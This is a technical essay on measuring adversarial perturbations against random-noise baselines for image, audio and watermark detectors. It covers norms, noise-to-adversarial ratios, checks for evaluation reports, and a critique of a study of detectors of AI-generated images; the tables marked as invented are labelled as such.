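Plain ℓ2 is the least accurate of the three without an attack, but under attack it does far better than LPIPS. Adding δ to an image can change its ℓ2 distance from any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂, so a small perturbation can reverse the order only if the two distances were already close. A network can amplify a small change, so LPIPS has no comparably tight limit. DISTS did well in this test, but changing a single pixel reversed 67% of its correct answers, compared with 43% for ℓ2. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the perturbations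 were imperceptible but didn't test this with participants.

This weakness could bias a comparison with noise. In the radio study by Zhang and colleagues, an adversarial perturbation changed the network's last layer much more than random noise of the same size did. If image networks behave similarly and the perturbation carries over to the network inside LPIPS, LPIPS will score the attack as larger than equally visible noise, making the noise-to-adversarial ratio too low.

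### The case for norms

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They instead put a person in the search. An algorithm proposes altered images, the person picks those most similar to the original, and the algorithm uses the choices to propose new ones. About ten questions to the person were enough to find a misclassified image. However, the choices only rank the images, so they don't give a perturbation size by which a tester could divide a noise threshold.

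Norms remain the better choice for most measurements. Anyone with the original and altered files can compute the same norm, whereas an LPIPS distance depends on the network and its training. Salamati and colleagues acknowledge that norms are quick to compute, which matters in a search that evaluates the distance many times. The best small step under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ also has a simple formula, while Laidlaw and colleagues had to approximate the step for LPIPS.

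Norms also make proofs possible. Certified lower bounds are stated in a norm, and the √d relation between noise and attack sizes comes from ℓ2 geometry. Listener ratings have no obvious counterpart to either result.

Whether people can notice a perturbation isn't always the right test either. Borji argues that a system should resist noticeable changes too, because nobody can check every input to a system that runs at scale. But a claim that a perturbation is inaudible needs evidence from a listening test rather than a norm.

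### Shifts, rotations and replaced passages

Norms are especially poor measures of how visible a change is when the change moves content. Borji notes that a slight shift or rotation of an image can produce a large ℓp distance while being almost impossible to see. In a 32 by 32 greyscale image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels by 1, the full range from black to white, so the ℓ∞ norm is 1 and the ℓ2 norm is about 5.7. Changing every pixel by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1.0.

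Sound behaves the same way. A 500 Hz tone repeats every two milliseconds, so a delay of one millisecond turns each sample into its negative. The perturbation has twice the norm of the tone, or a PSR of 6 dB, but the tone sounds the same. Pixels, degrees or milliseconds are better units for such changes. A tester can then compare the smallest shift that defeats the detector with shifts drawn at random.

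An attack that replaces part of a recording is harder to measure on such a scale. In *MAIA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the passages that most affected a music classifier's output and had a generative model rewrite them, guided by the classifier. In the white-box tests, this fooled a cover-song identifier and a genre classifier on about 93% of tracks. A hundred listeners rated the altered music on a scale where 5 meant no perceivable difference. The rewritten tracks scored 4.0 and 3.8, while two attacks that add noise-like perturbations scored between 3.1 and 3.4.

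A norm could easily give the opposite ranking. Replacing a tenth of a steadily loud clip with an unrelated, equally loud passage gives a PSR of −7 dB over the whole clip, the same as adding white noise with a fifth of the music's power. A fairer random baseline would rewrite randomly chosen passages without guidance from the classifier, but Liu and colleagues compared their method only with other attacks.

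Duan and colleagues came closer to such a comparison on YouTube. They mixed in an extra, randomly chosen instrument that played the song's own notes. At a predicted rating of 2.5, this got 31% of clips past Content ID. When their attack chose the instruments and their volumes, 80% got past at almost the same rating (2.53). The attack could combine several instruments, which may account for part of its advantage.

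### Which comparisons hold across signals

Raw ℓ2 norms and ℓ∞ sizes are not a reliable basis for comparing a perturbation of a song with one of an image. Perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs) can be used to compare power between audio and radio, provided that testers average over similar stretches of signal and treat the signal's average value in the same way. PSRs don't measure how noticeable a change is. Testers could compare that across pictures and sounds by measuring the share of people who can tell the altered version from the original, if they used the same procedure for both.

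The noise-to-adversarial ratio has no unit, so it is the most tempting figure to compare across signals. It still depends on the number of values. The table sets three ℓ2 ratios beside the values that a flat boundary would give at a 1% failure rate:

| Test | Values (d) | Measured ratio | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten fours and fives, linear classifier | 784 | 12 | 12 |
| Radio modulation, Flowers and colleagues | 256 | 2.5 | 7 |
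| AudioTag, default attack | 240,000 | 3 | 210 |

The radio classifier and AudioTag have similar ratios, but AudioTag's is much further below its flat-boundary value. This doesn't show that AudioTag is more robust, because its attack was a transfer attack, the radio attack took a single step, and both tests used failure criteria well above 1%. The same ratio can therefore arise for different reasons, and only tests with the same failure rate and equally strong attacks could distinguish these reasons.

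## Judging a reported comparison

Suppose a report claims that a detector needs 20 times more random noise than adversarial perturbation. The figure comes from dividing one measured size by another, so it means little unless the tester measured both in the same way. A reader can make five checks:

1. Both sizes should be in the same norm, unit and value range, measured after clipping. If the noise is Gaussian, the reader needs the RMS sizes as well as the ℓ∞ norms, because the noise's rare extreme values inflate the ℓ∞ ratio.
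2. Both tests should use the same inputs, leaving out those that the detector misses without any perturbation, and the same criterion for success. "90% success" can mean 90% of inputs in the attack test and 90% of draws in the noise test.
3. The report should contain evidence that the attack came close to the minimum.
4. It should state the noise distribution, the failure rate μ and the number of draws per input.
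5. It should show how much the ratio varies between inputs.

The evidence about the attack is the hardest part to judge. A certified lower bound close to the size of the attack's perturbation would show that the attack found nearly the smallest one that works, but few detectors have such a bound. Without one, the reader can look for several different attacks and for a result that hardly changes when the search runs longer. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves, and starting from random points at least once, which can reduce the size of the perturbation by 10%. An optimality index like the one used by Scionis and colleagues also helps, though it only compares an attack with other attacks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many tests rely on mismatched models, unverified software and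 unequal amounts of computation, so a report should also state the models, software and amount of computation used.

A single ratio can hide a lot of variation between inputs. Suppose three inputs have minimum adversarial perturbations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and noise thresholds of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The ratio of the means, the ratio of the medians and the median of the individual ratios are all 10, but the individual ratios are 40, 10 and 2.5.

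A report that fails a check may still be useful if the reader can tell which way the error goes:

| Fault | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| The attack stops short of the minimum | Too low |
| The noise test stops at the first failure | Too low |
| The attack's average leaves out inputs on which it failed | Too high |
| The noise size is the nominal level before clipping | Too high |
| The noise has to defeat a larger share of inputs than the attack | Too high |

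If every fault makes the reported ratio too low, "at least 20 times" is still a fair claim, but "about 20 times" isn't. If some faults make the ratio too low and others make it too high, neither claim is safe.

### What the ratio measures

The table below describes four invented detectors, with RMS sizes on a scale from 0 to 1. It includes the true minimum, which a real tester would rarely know.

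| Detector | Noise threshold | Smallest attack found | True minimum | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 20 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 20 |
| C (a copy of A, tested with a weaker attack) | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 5 |
| D (A after training with noise) | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 25 |

Detectors A and B have the same ratio, but B fails under noise and attacks less than a third as large as those that defeat A. C is exactly as robust as A, and its ratio is a quarter of A's only because the tester used a weaker attack. D has the highest ratio, but it withstands the most noise, and the smallest perturbation that actually defeats it is larger than for any other detector. A reader who took a low ratio as a sign of robustness would rank C first and D last. Ford and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks, where training on noise raised the level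 of noise the networks withstood more than it raised the distance to the nearest error.

The ratio measures how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction of the perturbation. To choose between detectors, a reader needs both the adversarial and the noise sizes, because the detectors' ranking can differ between the two. In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of video watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify a video as AI-generated. Of the three detectors they attacked with white-box methods, VideoSeal was the most robust against watermark removal but the least robust to Gaussian noise, so it should have the lowest noise-to-adversarial ratio. Whether it is the best choice depends on whether the operator worries more about noisy copies or about an adversary with access to the detector.

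The ratio of random noise size to adversarial perturbation size is also easier to interpret when compared with the value a flat decision boundary would give. At a 1% failure rate, a ratio of 20 is normal for an image with 3,072 values but suspiciously low for one with 150,528, where a flat boundary would give 167.

### Stronger baselines than white noise

In high dimensions, even a weak attack can defeat a detector with a much smaller perturbation than white noise needs. With a flat boundary and 150,528 input values, white noise would have to be about 17 times larger than the perturbations from an attack that produced ones ten times the minimum size. A large ratio is therefore poor evidence that the attack was good. It is also a poor guide to how the detector handles everyday disturbances, which are rarely white.

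Part of the attack's advantage may come from using the right frequencies, which coloured noise can also do. A tester can make a demanding baseline by taking the adversarial perturbation, keeping its power at each frequency and randomising the phases, which determine where the peaks and troughs fall. Suppose white noise defeats a detector at an RMS size of 0.20, this matched noise at 0.05 and the attack at 0.01. The 20-fold difference between white noise and the attack is then a factor of 4 from the choice of frequencies multiplied by a factor of 5 from the exact pattern.

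Compression and filtering test something else, because they remove detail from the input. This matters for detectors of AI-generated images, which often rely on faint traces in the pixels. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives the balanced accuracy of five such detectors (the average of the accuracy on real and on generated images, so guessing scores 50%):

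| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG, quality 30 | Gaussian blur, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 74.7% | 84.5% |
| CuRe (the paper's own) | 92.8% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Blur barely affects UnivFD but lowers DRCT's score by nearly ten points, while compression lowers both scores by about nine or ten. A detector's robustness to one kind of processing is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness to another.

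Some detectors fail under ordinary processing alone. *VoxWatermark* (2026) reports that two audio watermark detectors performed almost at chance under common signal distortions. An adversary may not need gradients to defeat such a detector, whatever its ratio for white noise.

The choice of baseline can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Jiang and colleagues found that all the video watermarks they tested survived blurring, which developers commonly include in training, but were more vulnerable to JPEG and MPEG-4 compression. A report should therefore state which distortions the detector was trained on, if the tester knows.

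To test compression, the tester can lower the quality setting until a stated share of inputs gets past the detector, then report that setting and the RMS size of the change it causes. Unlike random noise, compression has no standard deviation to increase, and it gives the same result every time it is applied to the same input at the same setting.

### When noise does as well as the attack

Any noise draw that defeats the detector is itself a perturbation, so the smallest perturbation that defeats the detector on that input can't have a larger norm than the draw. If the attack returned a larger one, it failed to find the smallest perturbation. In high dimensions, even a result equal in norm to the smallest successful noise draw is suspicious, because a competent attack should find a much smaller perturbation.

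In their 2019 evaluation guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advise trying at least 10,000 random noise samples of the correct norm on each input and checking that they succeed less often than white-box attacks. They also describe a random search that starts far from the original input and, after each success, tries only smaller perturbations. About a hundred inputs with a few hundred thousand samples each should be enough. If this search defeats the detector where other attacks failed, those attacks need improvement.

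It is best to compare the two input by input. Suppose an attack defeats a detector on 60 of 100 inputs and random noise of the same norm does so on 20. The attack succeeds three times as often, but if eight of those 20 inputs are among the 40 where it failed, then it missed a perturbation that would have worked on each of those eight.

An attack can find smaller perturbations than random noise does and still be weak. With a flat boundary and an input of 3,072 values, the smallest successful perturbation from 300,000 random draws is typically still about 12 times the minimum size, so an attack could return perturbations ten times the minimum size and still beat noise. A low ratio can also be correct for some detectors. If the boundary is the same distance from an input in every direction, no direction needs a smaller perturbation than any other, and the true ratio is 1.

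The guidelines list several other signs of a failed attack:

- an iterative attack does worse than a single step;
- a larger budget leads to fewer successes;
- a transfer attack or gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack;
- the detector still does better than guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image on a scale from 0 to 1 into plain grey.

Carlini and colleagues intended the guidelines as a living document because they expected specific advice to go out of date quickly, but a copy of the repository lists no substantive revision after the first version. The closest thing to an update is a 2020 paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which shares several authors with the guidelines. It defeated thirteen recently published defences, even though their developers had tried to test them with attacks adapted to each defence. This result supports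 the guidelines' original warning that a test can satisfy the whole checklist and still miss a serious weakness.

### Checking a study of AI-generated image detectors

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on seven detectors of AI-generated images. They used 1,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, 200 real and 800 generated. The perturbations came from a transfer attack that didn't use the detector under test. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the ℓ∞ budget ε and values clipped at ±ε.

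The attack's average success rate over the seven detectors was 64.8% at a budget of 8/255, 78.7% at 16/255 and 86.8% at 32/255. The rate for random noise was between 9.8% and 15.9%.

These rates measure the relative fall in AUROC, not a share of images. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as 50% success. Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed both real and generated images, so an attack can reverse the ranking and bring the AUROC close to 0. Noise that only destroyed all the useful information would leave it at 0.5, which is an average success rate of a little over 40% for these seven detectors. The attack can therefore reach a higher rate than such noise could, but the noise they tested stayed well below even 40%.

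Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ limit, ε, but their RMS sizes probably differ. The clipped noise has an RMS size of about 0.72ε, while the attack's can be anything up to ε. This difference can't explain the result, because noise with a limit of 32/255 has an RMS size of about 23/255, nearly three times the largest possible for the attack at 8/255, and it still did far less damage.

The study doesn't give a noise-to-adversarial ratio because it used fixed budgets and didn't search for a minimum or a threshold, but a reader can work out a rough lower bound. Noise lowered AUROC by at most 15.9%, presumably at the largest budget, while the attack lowered it by 64.8% at a quarter of that budget. For a 15.9% fall, the ratio is therefore more than 4 by ℓ∞ and more than about 2.9 by RMS size.

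The true ratio is probably much higher, because a transfer attack rarely finds the smallest perturbation. In separate white-box tests at 16/255, the AUROC of every detector fell to 0.05 or lower, while the transfer attack left AUROCs of up to 0.36. The transfer attack's strength also depended on tuning, since changing one setting at 8/255 reduced its success rate from 64.8% to 40.1%.

Two of the warning signs from the guidelines appear in the white-box results for Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector. When the budget doubled from 16/255 to 32/255, the success rate fell from 93.7% to 91.6%, and at the larger budget the transfer attack reached 98.5%. The white-box search must have missed more effective perturbations within the budget. The results therefore understate how well the attack could do, which doesn't undermine the comparison with noise.

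At 16/255, the transfer attack's success rate ranged from 54.7% to 97.6% across the seven detectors, but the noise figures are given only as averages over all seven. A reader therefore can't tell whether the detector that best resisted the attack also best resisted noise, or whether noise affected the same few images every time.

White noise was also the only baseline in this comparison. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and mild Gaussian noise substantially reduced the performance of several older detectors of AI-generated images. Compression might have come closer than white noise to doing as much damage as the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude only that the damage came from the adversarial search rather than from general corruption of the image. Their results support this for white noise, but they would need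 a compression baseline to support it for corruption in general.

### A model report

The following report describes a test of a detector of AI-generated speech and gives the details needed for the five checks. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | At a 1% failure rate, white noise had to be at least 40 times as large as the adversarial perturbation (median over clips, RMS size). |
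| Inputs | 400 generated clips of two seconds at 16,000 samples per second (d = 32,000). The detector flagged 388 of them unaltered, and both tests use only these. |
| Unit | RMS size after clipping, for samples between −1 and 1 |
| Attack | Three white-box searches with ten random starts each, keeping the smallest success for each clip. At least one search succeeded on every clip. |
| Evidence of a near-minimum | Doubling the number of steps lowered the median size by 2%. There is no certified lower bound. |
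| Adversarial size | Median 0.0010; middle half of clips 0.0006 to 0.0017 |
| Noise | White Gaussian, 500 draws per clip, μ = 1% |
| Noise threshold | Median 0.042; middle half 0.030 to 0.058. Six clips had no threshold up to 0.3, the highest level tested. |
| Ratio for each clip | Median 40; middle half 24 to 71. A flat boundary would give 77. |
| Other baselines | Noise with the attack's spectrum had a median threshold of 0.009. MP3 compression at 64 kbit/s defeated the detector on 3% of clips. |
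| Test for a failed attack | On every clip, the adversarial perturbation was smaller than the smallest noise draw that defeated the detector. |
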